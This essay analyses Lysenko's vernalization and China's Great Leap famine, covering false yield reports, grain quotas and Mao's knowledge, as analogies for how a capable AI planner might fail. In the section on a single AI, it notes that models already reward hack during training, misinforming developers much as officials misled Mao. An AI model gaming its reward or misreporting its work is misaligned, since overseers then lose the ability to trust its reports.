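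Vernalization spread much further than its results justified. Burda reports that farms sowed vernalized crops on 2.1 million hectares in 1935, 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940. Yet in 1935 the agronomist Pyotr Konstantinov analysed a large body of yield data and found an average gain of only about 4 kilograms per hectare, a twentieth of what Lysenko claimed. Burda is a journalist rather than a historian of science, so the figures may not be exact.

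If Konstantinov was right, vernalization increased an ordinary Soviet wheat harvest by about half of one per cent. Farmers typically sow more than 100 kilograms of wheat seed per hectare. A farm that had to double this amount would have used far more grain than it gained, unless Konstantinov had already subtracted the extra seed. Preparing the seed also took labour. So vernalization probably did not cause the crops to fail, but it may well have left farms with less grain than if they had done nothing.

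Flores views the technique more favorably, arguing that it sometimes worked and that Lysenko first became famous for giving the state results when it badly needed them. This is compatible with Konstantinov's average, since farmers who had lost their winter wheat to frost and had no spring seed could still get a crop that year by chilling some winter seed. The mistake was to use an emergency measure routinely on millions of hectares.

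According to Flores, local officials increasingly stopped using vernalized seed in the 1940s, even though public praise for Lysenko's methods continued. They had to produce a harvest, and they gave up the technique when they saw that it didn't help. Vernalization passes the second test for them as clearly as the sparrow campaign does for Mao.

It is less clear that better yield data would have changed Stalin's mind, because he had long believed in the inheritance of acquired traits. Borinskaya and colleagues describe how Lysenko wrote to him in October 1947 about his work on branching wheat and asked for support against the geneticists. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat commercially had failed. Stalin replied within days that Michurin's theory, as Lysenko called his own, was the only scientific one in biology.

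### How much Lysenkoism cost

Estimates of the total damage vary widely, partly because people measure different things. A Linda Hall Library page repeats the common claim that Stalin and Lysenko set Soviet agronomy back 50 years, and mentions widespread crop failures. The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin, quoted in the London Review of Books' *The Dialectical Biologist*, wrote that Lysenkoism set Soviet genetics back by a generation. But in an earlier essay, which Young reviews, they presented wheat statistics that showed no clear harm to yields.

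These last two findings are consistent. Lysenko could ruin Soviet genetics without much effect on that year's wheat harvest, because most farm work depends little on theories of heredity. Some good breeding also continued. Pavel Lukyanenko, a Soviet wheat breeder, used standard genetic methods to develop high-yielding varieties when Lysenko was most powerful, crossing local wheats with short-stemmed ones from countries such as Italy and Japan.

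National yield statistics cannot settle the matter either, because they do not show what yields would have been without Lysenko. Breeding a new variety and getting it onto farms takes many years, so the 1948 purge of geneticists might have done most of its damage in the 1960s. Burda notes that European wheat yields were one and a half times Soviet yields in the 1950s and three times by the 1970s, and blames Lysenko for much of the country's agricultural trouble. Lysenko may well have caused some of that widening, but western Europe was also adopting short-stemmed wheat and using far more fertilizer in those decades, and much of the gap opened after he had lost power.

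Soviet farming had many other problems. Merl's *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity* finds that grain and potato yields in the 1930s were about 15% lower than on the small farms that collectivization had replaced. Peasants had lost many of their horses, and tractors did not make up for the loss until the 1950s. Weeds spread through badly worked fields, and farms gave up crop rotation. The state paid only about 20% of what it cost to produce the grain and potatoes it took, so collective farms had little reason to grow more. Farms lost another 20 to 30% of the crop during the harvest, depending on the weather.

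A technique that changed yields by a few kilograms per hectare would be almost invisible against losses of that size. No reliable figure exists for how much Lysenkoism reduced Soviet harvests in total, and any estimate probably includes some of the damage from collectivization. The doctrine was plainly false, but it is much harder to show that it caused disastrous harvests, so the Soviet case supports the incompetence reading less than its fame suggests.

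### Correct advice was available

So far these cases mostly support the view that false beliefs did the damage, but in each country somebody had told the government the truth. Zhu Xi had warned Mao about the sparrows, and leading Soviet specialists had asked for proper trials of vernalization in 1929. Merl points out that Soviet agricultural experts were among the best in the world at the end of the 1920s. One of them, Moisei Volf, had helped design the first Five-Year Plan for agriculture and warned publicly against hasty collectivization. The authorities arrested him in early 1933 and executed him soon after.

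If that is right, the fault was in how these governments chose what to believe, and more information would not have been enough. According to Flores, Soviet officials under the Five-Year Plans judged research by whether it would help meet the plan's goals, which favoured quick promises over slow breeding programmes. A scientist's class background also came to matter. In 1935 Lysenko told an audience that included Stalin that opponents of his work were class enemies, which made criticizing his evidence politically dangerous.

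Lysenko's evidence could be very thin. In 1937 he announced that he had converted a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into a spring wheat, based on an experiment with two plants, one of which had died. Critics answered that only controlled experiments with genetically pure plants could give reproducible results, but he moved on to another subject. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of a book by the historian Nils Roll-Hansen, agrees that Lysenko's crops failed to improve, but warns against reducing the story to a dictator who backed the wrong theory.

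Defenders of the incompetence reading can reply that choosing beliefs badly is itself incompetence, as in the sparrow campaign. Zhu had asked for research first, and the government could have spared the sparrows in a few counties for a couple of years and compared the harvests. That would have taken few resources, and a planner who cared only about grain should have wanted to know the result. On this view, a highly capable AI would run such a trial.

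This reply seems right about an ideal planner, but the reading now has to assume both that a capable AI would know more agronomy than Mao did and that it would act on what it knew when the answer was unwelcome. The first assumption isn't enough, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences knew enough about sparrows in the 1950s. The second is about how the AI makes decisions, which knowledge doesn't guarantee.

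These governments were also worse at choosing beliefs in some fields than in others. Burda writes that when Soviet officials were considering a purge of physics like the one in biology, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic bomb project, reportedly told the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria that if they banned Einstein, they could forget about the bomb. The officials left physics alone. Lysenko could blame poor harvests on his enemies for years, but nobody could have explained away a bomb that failed to explode.

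## How officials' incentives produced false reports

The belief that China had more grain than it could eat came out of the Great Leap itself, unlike Lysenko's ideas about crowded plants. Mao was wrong about the harvest partly because he judged thousands of officials below him on their reports of large harvests, and they were very good at producing those reports. The officials generally knew what was in their own fields. Pessimists can therefore reply to the incompetence reading that Mao was ignorant because his officials were competent at meeting the standard he set.

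### From target to report to the next target

Between 1955 and 1957 the government estimated the normal yield of each piece of land from past harvests and fixed the land's delivery quota for three years. Peasants who beat the estimate did not have to sell more grain to the state. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) explains that in 1958 the government switched to quotas based on the estimated harvest for the coming year. Mao was also encouraging provinces, counties and townships to compete on growth, so the officials who reported on the harvest now had a reason to overstate it.

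The contest for record yields began on 8 June 1958, when officials in Henan province claimed a wheat crop of 2,015 jin per mu. A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare, so this was about 15 tonnes per hectare, the yield that Lysenko had promised Stalin. By the end of the month the highest claim was 5,103 jin, and in September officials in Qinghai claimed 8,585, or about 64 tonnes per hectare. Record wheat crops today are still below 20 tonnes per hectare. Claims for rice rose from 3,275 jin per mu to 60,437 in under two months. People called these announcements "sputniks" or "satellites", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

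Some officials staged crops to support their false reports. In Huanjiang County, in the southern Chinese region of Guangxi, they had peasants dig up nearly ripe rice from many fields and replant it close together in a single plot of about one mu. In September they announced a yield of some 130,000 jin per mu, or almost 100 kilograms of grain per square metre. Anyone who inspected the plot would have seen a great deal of rice, but the transplanting added nothing to the county's harvest, which officials exaggerated by up to three times.

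Most of the distortion needed no staging. *Hyping The Numbers* (2005) describes how each level of government pressed the one below it for bigger figures, until villages were reporting satellites. The figures then travelled back up, and each level could add a little. If officials at $k$ levels each add a fraction $e$, a real harvest $Y$ reaches the capital as

$$R = (1+e)^k\,Y.$$

If officials at each of five levels exaggerate by 13.5%, $R$ is about 1.88 times $Y$, roughly the error in the national total for 1958. Many officials exaggerated by far more, but an error that large can build up without any of them telling a very large lie.

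The inflated reports then shaped the next round of targets. Mao and other leaders began to worry about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed sowing less to rest the land. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

Quotas rose with reported harvests. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) notes that the state required local officials to collect 80 to 90% of any surplus. Each ton an official invented therefore raised the quota by 0.8 to 0.9 tons, which villagers had to supply from their own food. An official who had claimed a doubled harvest in 1958 could report less in 1959 only by saying the harvest had collapsed or admitting that the earlier claim was false.

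### Reported and real harvests

After the famine, government statisticians recalculated the 1958 harvest at about 200 million tons, down from the reported 375 million. The exaggeration was 88% for 1958 and 59% for 1959, according to He and Wu. Officials exaggerated in all 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures. The table shows five of these provinces and the national total, in millions of tons.

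| | Reported for 1958 | Corrected later | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 375 | 200 | 88% |
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu each reported exactly 22.5 million tons, a round 45 billion jin, although their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million tons. Officials seem to have picked a number that would look respectable next to the other reports instead of measuring the harvest.

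The leaders knew that officials exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tons, which allowed for false reporting, and he guaranteed at least 375 million.

Knowing the average exaggeration would have helped planners only partly. Together, the 22 provinces reported about 2.25 times what they had harvested. Dividing every report by 2.25 would have given the right total, but it would have credited Shandong with 22 million tons when it had 12 million, and Jilin with under 3 million when it had over 5 million. Planners would still have taken too much grain from villages whose officials exaggerated most.

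Fan and colleagues connect this to the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", in which a worker whose pay depends on a boss's opinion reports what the boss already seems to believe. A rational boss expects this and corrects for it, so the boss's decisions are unbiased on average but rest on less information. Mao's decisions, however, were badly biased, and Fan and colleagues think his own wishful thinking probably kept him from correcting enough. If so, the incentives of lower officials explain only part of the error.

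### Why an honest report was the losing move

In the autumn of 1958, a county Party secretary might see every neighbouring county claim to have doubled its harvest. Reporting an honest figure would make the county look like a failure or the secretary seem to doubt the Great Leap, while a false figure would bring praise and a higher quota, from which the villagers would suffer. An honest secretary would not have stood out if every county had reported honestly, but no secretary could bring that about alone.

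Officials had also just seen the Party punish doubters. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which began in June 1957, the Party branded nearly half a million people rightists, and criticizing grain procurement was one of the main grounds for the label. The Party then purged Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, the province where the contest for record yields began. Ke Qingshi, who strongly supported Mao, rose to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body.

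In 1959, at a leadership meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote to Mao criticizing the widespread false reporting, and Mao purged him. Li Rui, then Mao's secretary, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that nobody had the courage to defend the critics. Li lost his own post and went to work in the countryside. Local officials kept reporting high yields.

A few officials did report shortages that year. According to Fan and colleagues, the central government expressed concern and told them to find a solution themselves. Their reports had made them responsible for the shortage but had not brought them any grain. Some months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine in their areas had become worse.

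Statisticians were in a similar position. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices and relied on bureaus that local governments controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the heads of provincial bureaus to report whatever agricultural figures would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the real ones in case the central government asked for them later. Provincial offices may therefore have held accurate figures while the central government planned with false ones. China had no free press, and no legal grain market in which rising prices might have revealed a shortage.

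He and Wu tested whether fear made officials exaggerate more. They used local histories to count the people purged in each of 1,389 counties, and they collected 1,888 claims of high yields that the People's Daily printed for 865 counties. A county with 226 purge victims was only about two percentage points more likely to announce a high yield in a given year than a county with 55, and the estimate is imprecise. The newspaper also chose which claims to print, so the printed claims are a rough measure of how much officials lied.

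The same difference in victims was associated with about 8% higher mortality during the famine. Two earlier campaigns, against counter-revolutionaries and against corruption, show no such link. This makes it more likely that punishing people for disagreeing about grain raised mortality, and less likely that the purge figures simply reflect which counties had brutal governments.

### Promotion as a motive

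Ambition may have added to the fear. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by the Party rank of their leaders. The Party's Central Committee had full members and, below them, alternate members. The Politburo ranked above both and had about 20 members, according to Farley (2011) in *Displays of Loyalty*, a blog post on the study. Most Politburo members had founded the Party or fought in its wars before 1949, so a full member of the Central Committee without that history had little chance of rising further. An alternate could still hope for full membership, which brought much more power and privilege. If career ambition made leaders more radical, alternates should have been more radical than full members.

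Kung and Chen measured radicalism by excessive grain procurement. They found that the excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee, which corresponded to roughly 1.11 more excess deaths per 1,000 people. Political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

Relying on that last figure would be a mistake. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that Kung and Chen's article may contain errors "that make the core findings unreliable", including mistakes in how they compiled or calculated their indicators. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis.

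*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) re-examines the question with a different design, comparing full and alternate members who ranked close to the line between the two groups and so should have been alike in most other ways. The gap in procurement between them was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members. This supports the career explanation, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, and the grain that officials took is only indirect evidence of what they reported. Ambition probably contributed to the famine, but its share is unknown.

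### Lysenko's questionnaires

Lysenko's evidence for vernalization had a similar weakness. He claimed that the treatment raised wheat yields by 15%, based on questionnaires filled in by collective farms rather than controlled experiments on them. The government had ordered farms to use the technique, so a chairman who reported no gain might seem to be admitting that he had done it badly. A farm whose treated seed had gone mouldy had little reason to return the form. Without an untreated strip in the same field, even an honest chairman could only guess how much the treatment had changed the yield.

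Researchers who measured the difference got much less impressive results. Konstantinov's yield data showed almost no benefit. In 1936 he published a critique with Doncho Kostov, a Bulgarian geneticist working in the Soviet Union, and the plant breeder Petr Lisitsyn. Borinskaya and colleagues name Lisitsyn among the four specialists who had asked for thorough testing in 1929.

Unlike Chinese leaders in 1958, Soviet leaders therefore had an independent measurement that contradicted the favourable reports, but they kept expanding the area sown with vernalized seed. The questionnaires did more to give them numbers they preferred than to hide the truth from them.

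Challenging those numbers was also becoming more dangerous. In April 1937 Lysenko complained that the Lenin Academy's leaders were giving his work too little support. Soon afterwards the authorities shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and two of his deputies.

### Did pursuing the target create the false belief?

China's grain figures largely meet the third test. The same government had responded to bad news a few years earlier. When floods ruined crops along the Yangtze in 1954, it cut grain procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent in another 0.45 million. The comparison is imperfect because a flood is harder to hide than a failed policy and easier to excuse. But officials in 1954 did not have to fear that reporting a poor harvest would mark them as enemies of the Great Leap.

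*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) argues that the government already believed, before the false reports, that collective farming would greatly raise productivity, an idea it took from Soviet economic doctrine. Harvests had also grown as collectivization advanced between 1953 and 1957. The leaders' optimism encouraged officials to report false data, and the wild claims of 1958 then seemed to confirm that optimism. Acting on this belief, the government moved labour and other resources out of farming, which An and colleagues estimate caused 28.6% of the fall in grain output.

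Mao also found the figures useful. Fan and colleagues report that he thought some competition over record yields was good for morale. According to He and Wu, he needed the records to silence colleagues who opposed his plans. If so, he was not simply a victim of deception. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* argues that he received many reports of the horror in the countryside and still pushed for more grain.

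False reports explain less of the Soviet case than of the Chinese one. Lysenko's theory of heredity was not based on farm questionnaires, but the belief that vernalization was raising yields across the country depended on figures the campaign itself had generated.

Neither reading fits these results neatly. Mao wanted more grain and got less, as the incompetence reading predicts, but better agronomy would not have corrected the reports. The local officials most resembled a competent optimizer with a bad objective. They understood their circumstances fairly well, wanted to stay safe and rise in the Party, and could push the proxy as high as they dared. None of them had much power alone, and their reports did so much harm only because the government believed them or found it convenient to.

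### When a single AI would escape the problem

Optimists can answer that the false reports arose because many agents had divided interests, and that a single AI system with its own instruments need not have subordinates who lie to it.

This answer is good wherever the AI can check things for itself. To estimate a country's wheat yield, for example, it could choose small plots at random, then have machines harvest them and weigh the grain. If yields vary between plots with a standard deviation of half the average, then 400 plots give the average with a standard error of

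$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{400}} = 2.5\%.$$

China's reported grain harvest for 1958 was 88% too high. Mao eventually tried a crude check on what officials told him. After news of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, reached him in October 1960, he asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

The answer also holds when an AI relies on other people who have no stake in its conclusions. A technician who reads a rain gauge gains nothing by misreporting the rain, unless officials use the reading to decide who gets drought relief.

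It fails when the people supplying the data depend on what the AI does with it. Suppose an AI sets hospital budgets according to the waiting times they report. Every hospital then has a reason to change how it records them. A very capable AI would expect this and discount the reports, but as with the 22 provinces, it could not tell from the average exaggeration which hospital was telling the truth. The hospitals might also use capable AI systems to prepare their figures.

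Replacing the officials with AI would not necessarily prevent false reports. An AI that assigns work to other AI systems and judges them by their own reports could face the same problem. If those systems are all copies of that AI, they might share its objective and so have no reason to mislead it. But if developers trained each copy to earn a high score for its own task, the copies could have much the same incentives as rival counties.

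During training, the AI is the subordinate. Some models already reward hack, which is much like giving their developers a false report. Giving the AI better instruments would not solve the problem, because the developers would still be misinformed.

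## Grain procurement and what the leaders knew

False harvest figures did most of their harm when the government used them to decide how much grain to take. Whether accurate figures would have saved lives depends on how much food there was and what the government would have done if it had known.

### How much food the villages kept

Meng and colleagues first calculate how much grain was left per rural person in 19 provinces by subtracting state procurement from harvest figures that the government corrected after Mao's death. They estimate that an average villager, counting children and the elderly, needed about 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive.

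| Harvest | Million tons | Share the state took | Calories left per villager per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 2,842 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 2,168 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | 2,080 |

The 1959 harvest had to last through the spring of 1960, when most of the victims died. Yet it left villagers, on average, with almost three times the food they needed to survive and about a quarter more than they needed for heavy work. The state would have had to take 73% of that harvest to bring the average down to the survival level.

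The survival figure seems low for people who had to get through a whole winter, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the average was also above the working level. The harvest figures raise a more serious doubt. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, warns that if they still contain some of the Leap's exaggeration and count unhusked grain, planners had much less room for error. The accounting also treats everything the villages kept as food, although they needed some for seed.

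Even so, an average this high is hard to reconcile with mass starvation unless some villages had far less than others. Death rates did vary much more between provinces during the famine than in other years.

### Why fertile regions starved

Meng and colleagues found that provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, although one would expect people in the least fertile regions to starve first. In ordinary years, a province's death rate had no clear relationship with how much grain it grew per person.

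Officials had falsified many harvest reports, so the study did not rely on them for this comparison. It estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and population, using a formula fitted to years outside the Great Leap. It also checked the result in 511 counties by counting how many people of each age were still alive in 1990. Famine kills small children and prevents births, so a hard-hit county has unusually few people born around 1960. This check found the same pattern within provinces. Differences in political zeal do not explain it, since the fertile provinces seem, if anything, to have been slightly less zealous.

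The main sample leaves out Sichuan, Gansu, Guizhou and Qinghai, four of the six provinces that a review in the London Review of Books lists as the worst hit. Adding Gansu, Guizhou and Qinghai did not change the finding, but the larger sample still omits Sichuan. That province's own police counted 10.6 million deaths, according to *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, an essay by the historian Frank Dikötter.

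Ó Gráda reports that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest. This conflicts less with the other account than it seems to, since a region can grow plenty of grain per person and still be poor. Both accounts also treat the fall in the harvest as central.

Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the government set quotas. It wanted everything a region grew beyond its own needs, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed the amounts early in the year. Checking a harvest properly often took more than twelve months, so planners projected from harvests at least two years old. When the new crop came in, they could not easily change the quota.

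Even if the state began in 1958 to base grain quotas on estimates of the coming harvest, as Fan and colleagues describe, it still set them before it knew how large the harvest would be.

Fixing quotas in advance had some merit. If a quota does not depend on this year's report, an official gains nothing by lying in it. But the state then can't respond to an honest report of a bad harvest.

### Two regions and a bad harvest

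Suppose the state expects a region to harvest $\hat P$ and wants to leave it $n$. It sets the quota at $\hat P - n$. If the real harvest is $P$, the region keeps

$$P - (\hat P - n) = n - (\hat P - P).$$

Every ton by which the state overestimates the harvest therefore comes out of what the villagers eat.

Suppose two regions each need 40 units of grain. The state expects harvests of 100 and 60, so it sets quotas of 60 and 20. Both harvests then fall by a quarter, to 75 and 45. After the state takes its quotas, the more productive region has 15 units left and the other has 25. Both go hungry, but the more productive region suffers more, because a quarter of a large harvest is more grain than a quarter of a small one. If the state had forecast the harvests correctly, it would have taken 35 and 5, leaving each region the 40 units it needed.

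This example simplifies one that Meng and colleagues use, in which the state also has to feed a city. In their version, a 20% fall leaves the richer region below subsistence, while the poorer one still has slightly more than it needs.

Their example assumes the government wanted to give everyone equal amounts of food, although they acknowledge that nobody knows its precise objective. Elsewhere they describe a harsher rule, under which the government took as much as it could while leaving rural workers enough to be productive. Suppose workers need only 28 of each region's 40 units. A state that counts only their needs and forecasts perfectly leaves 28 units in each region and takes the rest. Either the workers eat enough and the children, the old and the sick go hungry, or everybody shares the food and gets too little. This is an inference from the harsher rule, not a result of the study.

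| State plans to leave | Forecast | State takes | Villages keep | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 each | Wrong | 60 and 20 | 15 and 25 | 40 |
| 40 each | Right | 35 and 5 | 40 and 40 | 0 |
| 28 each | Wrong | 72 and 32 | 3 and 13 | 64 |
| 28 each | Right | 47 and 17 | 28 and 28 | 24 |

Under the harsher rule, a correct forecast cuts the shortfall from 64 units to 24. The remaining shortfall comes from the planner's objective, which fits a weak form of the optimization reading. The result doesn't fit the strong form, in which a better-informed planner does more harm, because a correct forecast reduces the shortfall under both rules.

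Accurate harvest reports could have hurt some villages, though. Before the Leap, local leaders had often under-reported their harvests, partly to keep grain for their own people, and the state would have taken that grain too if it had known about it.

The ages of the dead are consistent with the harsher rule, but they do not show that Beijing had decided to feed only workers, because the old and the very young are the most vulnerable in most famines. Old people and young children died at the highest rates, and Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, notes that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census. Dikötter's essay quotes an inspector in Sichuan who reported that communes gave no food to members too sick to work.

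### How many deaths correct forecasts would have prevented

To estimate the effect of the quotas, Meng and colleagues had to reconstruct what the planners expected. They assumed that planners took the harvest from two years earlier and projected it forward at the recent rate of growth:

$$\hat P_t = (1 + \bar g)^2\,P_{t-2},$$

where $\bar g$ is the province's average growth rate over the three years up to that harvest. They then compared death rates with the gap between this forecast and the real harvest.

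Death rates rose where the forecast was too high and were about normal where it was correct or too low. The model predicts 10.26 deaths per 1,000 people for a province with a correct forecast, and the actual average just before the famine was 10.66. During the famine, each extra kilogram in the forecast left villagers with about 0.7 kilograms less food.

The quota system accounts for between 32% and 43% of the famine's deaths, depending on which other factors the model includes. If 30 million people died, that is about 10 to 13 million. Most of those deaths occurred because the forecast errors varied between provinces. The average forecast was only about 15 kilograms per person too high, and if every province had faced an error of that size, the model predicts hardly any extra deaths.

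This is probably the best available estimate of what accurate harvest forecasts would have prevented, but it is rough. It combines two failures, taking too much grain in the autumn and sending relief too late, because the data cannot separate them. It also misses errors within a province, where one county might have lost far more than its neighbour.

A more basic problem with using this calculation as evidence of incompetence is that correct forecasts would have led the state to collect less grain. In the example with the gentler rule, the state collects 40 units instead of 80, leaving the city and the export trade with half of what they expected. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out this loss to the cities. To save those 10 to 13 million people, the government would have had to forecast the harvest correctly and also be willing to accept less grain.

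### Hunger and the next harvest

Taking too much grain also made the next harvest smaller. An and colleagues estimate that over-procurement caused 51.7% of the fall in grain output, because people who had eaten too little over the winter could not work properly in the spring. That is nearly twice the share they attribute to the diversion of labour and other resources. In 1958, the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the previous year's industrial workforce.

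In the published version of this study, *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61% of the fall to the two policies together, down from about 80% in the draft. Estimates for single causes can't simply be added to the sparrow study's figure of about a fifth, because each study divides up the decline differently.

These results favour the incompetence reading. A planner who cared only about extracting grain year after year would still want the peasants to be strong enough to plant. In An and colleagues' model, the government takes so much because of its mistaken faith in collective farms. Without that mistake, it would have had reason to take less, even if it cared nothing for the peasants.

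But it would have had reason to feed only the people who worked, because the old contributed little to the next harvest and small children would contribute nothing for years.

### What Beijing did not know

The central government was badly informed about deaths as well as grain. Garnaut points out that official death rates missed more than a third of the deaths between the 1953 and 1964 censuses. The annual population totals were worse, because they seem to have started from the economic plan's assumption about growth. Statisticians adjusted them only as far as the plan allowed, and commonly falsified them to show growth of 2 or 3% a year, so a planner who looked at them in 1960 would not have seen a famine.

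The official series agreed only when the leadership made accurate population statistics a priority. One such period began in late 1960, near the end of the famine. So the government could get better figures when it wanted them, and it was ignorant partly because it had not asked for them.

The leaders also had few other sources of information. Ó Gráda notes that China had no Soviet-style secret police watching the countryside, and that the British Embassy's China experts did not know what was happening. Even Liu Shaoqi discovered the scale of the disaster only when he visited home in 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that inflated yield reports kept the central government from recognizing the famine and organizing relief until two years after it began.

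Writers on the famine disagree about how much the leaders knew. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the government kept its policies partly because, without a free press, it did not know how badly the Leap had failed. The journalist Jasper Becker, in a review of Dikötter's book on the famine, answers that the Party compiled extensive statistics and sent its leaders blunt reports about the hunger. Becker concludes that Mao didn't care and cites Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, but Ó Gráda cites Li for the view that Mao probably didn't know.

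### Warnings the leaders disbelieved

Mao knew about some of the suffering early on. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) shows that in late autumn 1958 Mao strongly condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had already caused epidemics and deaths. He identified the pressure on officials to avoid looking like rightists as one cause. He demanded that officials fix these problems, but he would not accept that fixing them meant giving up the Leap.

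In the following months Mao seemed willing to listen to bad news, at least about industry. At a meeting in Shanghai on 26 March 1959, officials admitted that they would finish only 16 to 20 of the 98 steel-rolling mills planned for the quarter. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959), a record kept by Hebei province, Mao mocked ministers for still planning so badly after ten years' experience. When they complained of a transport shortage, he asked how large it was and suspected them of hiding how much they really had.

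He could therefore doubt both good and bad news from officials. But the government often doubted reports of grain shortages more than reports of plenty. It campaigned against peasants who hid grain, so it could take a village's report that it had none left as a sign of concealment.

The best chance to change course came at Lushan in July 1959, before the autumn procurement that caused most of the deaths. Peng Dehuai was the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. Meng and colleagues report that many of the others did not believe that harvests had fallen or that more people were dying. These leaders argued that if it was true, the cause was weak enforcement of the collective system, not high procurement, which made any bad harvest a reason for more of the same policy.

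Ó Gráda adds that Peng was protesting less about the famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase, so his warning may have been less clear to the leaders than it seems in hindsight. But they had heard enough to justify an investigation. Instead, Mao purged Peng and, as Bernstein describes, revived the Leap amid an extremely harsh campaign against rightists. That autumn, the state's share of the harvest in the 19 provinces rose from 19% to 24%, although the harvest had shrunk.

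Mao was therefore partly responsible for his own ignorance after Lushan. Reports of hunger counted as evidence of disloyalty, and he had removed the one colleague of his rank who had challenged him about the hunger. Better information would have helped only if it came in a form he could not dismiss.

Graphic reports from Xinyang arrived in October 1960, and Ó Gráda notes that by Dikötter's own account Mao was visibly shaken. Mao blamed counter-revolutionaries, but he also had abusive officials removed, and that same month he ordered a million workers in Gansu back from industry to farming. Concessions to the peasants followed, and in January 1961 he told the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century.

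So the second test gives different results at different dates. At Lushan, an accurate warning led Mao to intensify the policy. Fifteen months later, accurate reports helped to end it. By then there was far more evidence and more pressure from critics, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from what Mao had learned.

### Did Mao say that half should die?

Dikötter believes that Mao knew about the horror and accepted it. His best-known evidence is a remark he dates to the Shanghai meeting on 25 March 1959. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* translates Mao as saying that in a food shortage it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half had enough to eat.

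Garnaut, a historian of China, argued in a 2013 article that the document's wording does not support this reading. On his account, Mao was talking about large industrial projects and used people as a metaphor for them. Mao meant that the state should cancel half the projects and finish the rest, because all of them would fail if it spread its steel and labour too thinly. Garnaut also defends the estimates of 27 to 30 million famine deaths in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, against Chinese writers who deny that a massive famine happened.

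Dikötter replied that this would be a very strange metaphor to choose during mass starvation. Bernstein reads the line as hyperbole, like Mao's casual talk of losing half the population in a nuclear war. He points out that Mao had been troubled by 40,000 starvation deaths in Yunnan and, shortly after the Shanghai meeting, worried about 25.2 million people at risk.

The Hebei record supports Garnaut on the main point. It dates the remark to 26 March, during the report on industry. Officials were discussing which projects to cancel, and Deng Xiaoping had just said that the cuts must be bloody. Mao agreed that they were being too soft. He said that scattering their forces would wreck the Leap and asked whether, if nobody could eat their fill, everyone should die or only half. He then asked why they should attempt the plan's 1,078 projects if they could not finish them.

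In this version the line is also a question, whereas Dikötter, who worked from a copy in the Gansu archive, gives it as a statement. Meeting notes can easily differ on such a point. With either wording, the remark is poor evidence that Mao had decided to let peasants starve, though it does show how easily he could use their deaths as a figure of speech.

Dikötter's other evidence from the Shanghai meeting may matter more. He reports that Mao ordered the Party to procure up to a third of all the grain, much more than ever before. Whether this was a decision to starve people depends on how much grain Mao thought there was. Taking a third of the 375 million tons reported for 1958 would have left 250 million, which is more than the entire real harvest. Mao could therefore have believed that the villages would have plenty left, and the order alone doesn't show that he knew otherwise.

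Ó Gráda accuses the leaders of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2011) uses county data to test the claim that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the Party leadership. Bramall is unconvinced by that claim, but finds that the Party centre's zeal contributed significantly to the deaths and that the weather played only a minor role.

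### Exports, reserves and the cities

The state's use of the grain may be better evidence of its objective than anything Mao said. Meng and colleagues put grain exports in the late 1950s at about 2% of production, which would be 4 million tons from a harvest of 200 million tons. That would feed about 21 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day each.

The state also held large grain reserves, but most of the victims had died before it used them. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, running down 30 million tons of reserves, and China began importing more grain than it exported. If the 30-million-ton figure is right, those reserves could have fed more than 150 million people for a year at the same ration.

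Leaders who believed that the villages had plenty of grain had no reason to stop exporting it or to open the reserves, so the exports in 1959 are consistent with ignorance. The debt policy is harder to excuse as ignorance. According to China Law & Policy's *Book Review* of Dikötter's book, the government exported grain to repay its foreign debts by 1965, although its treaties allowed far longer.

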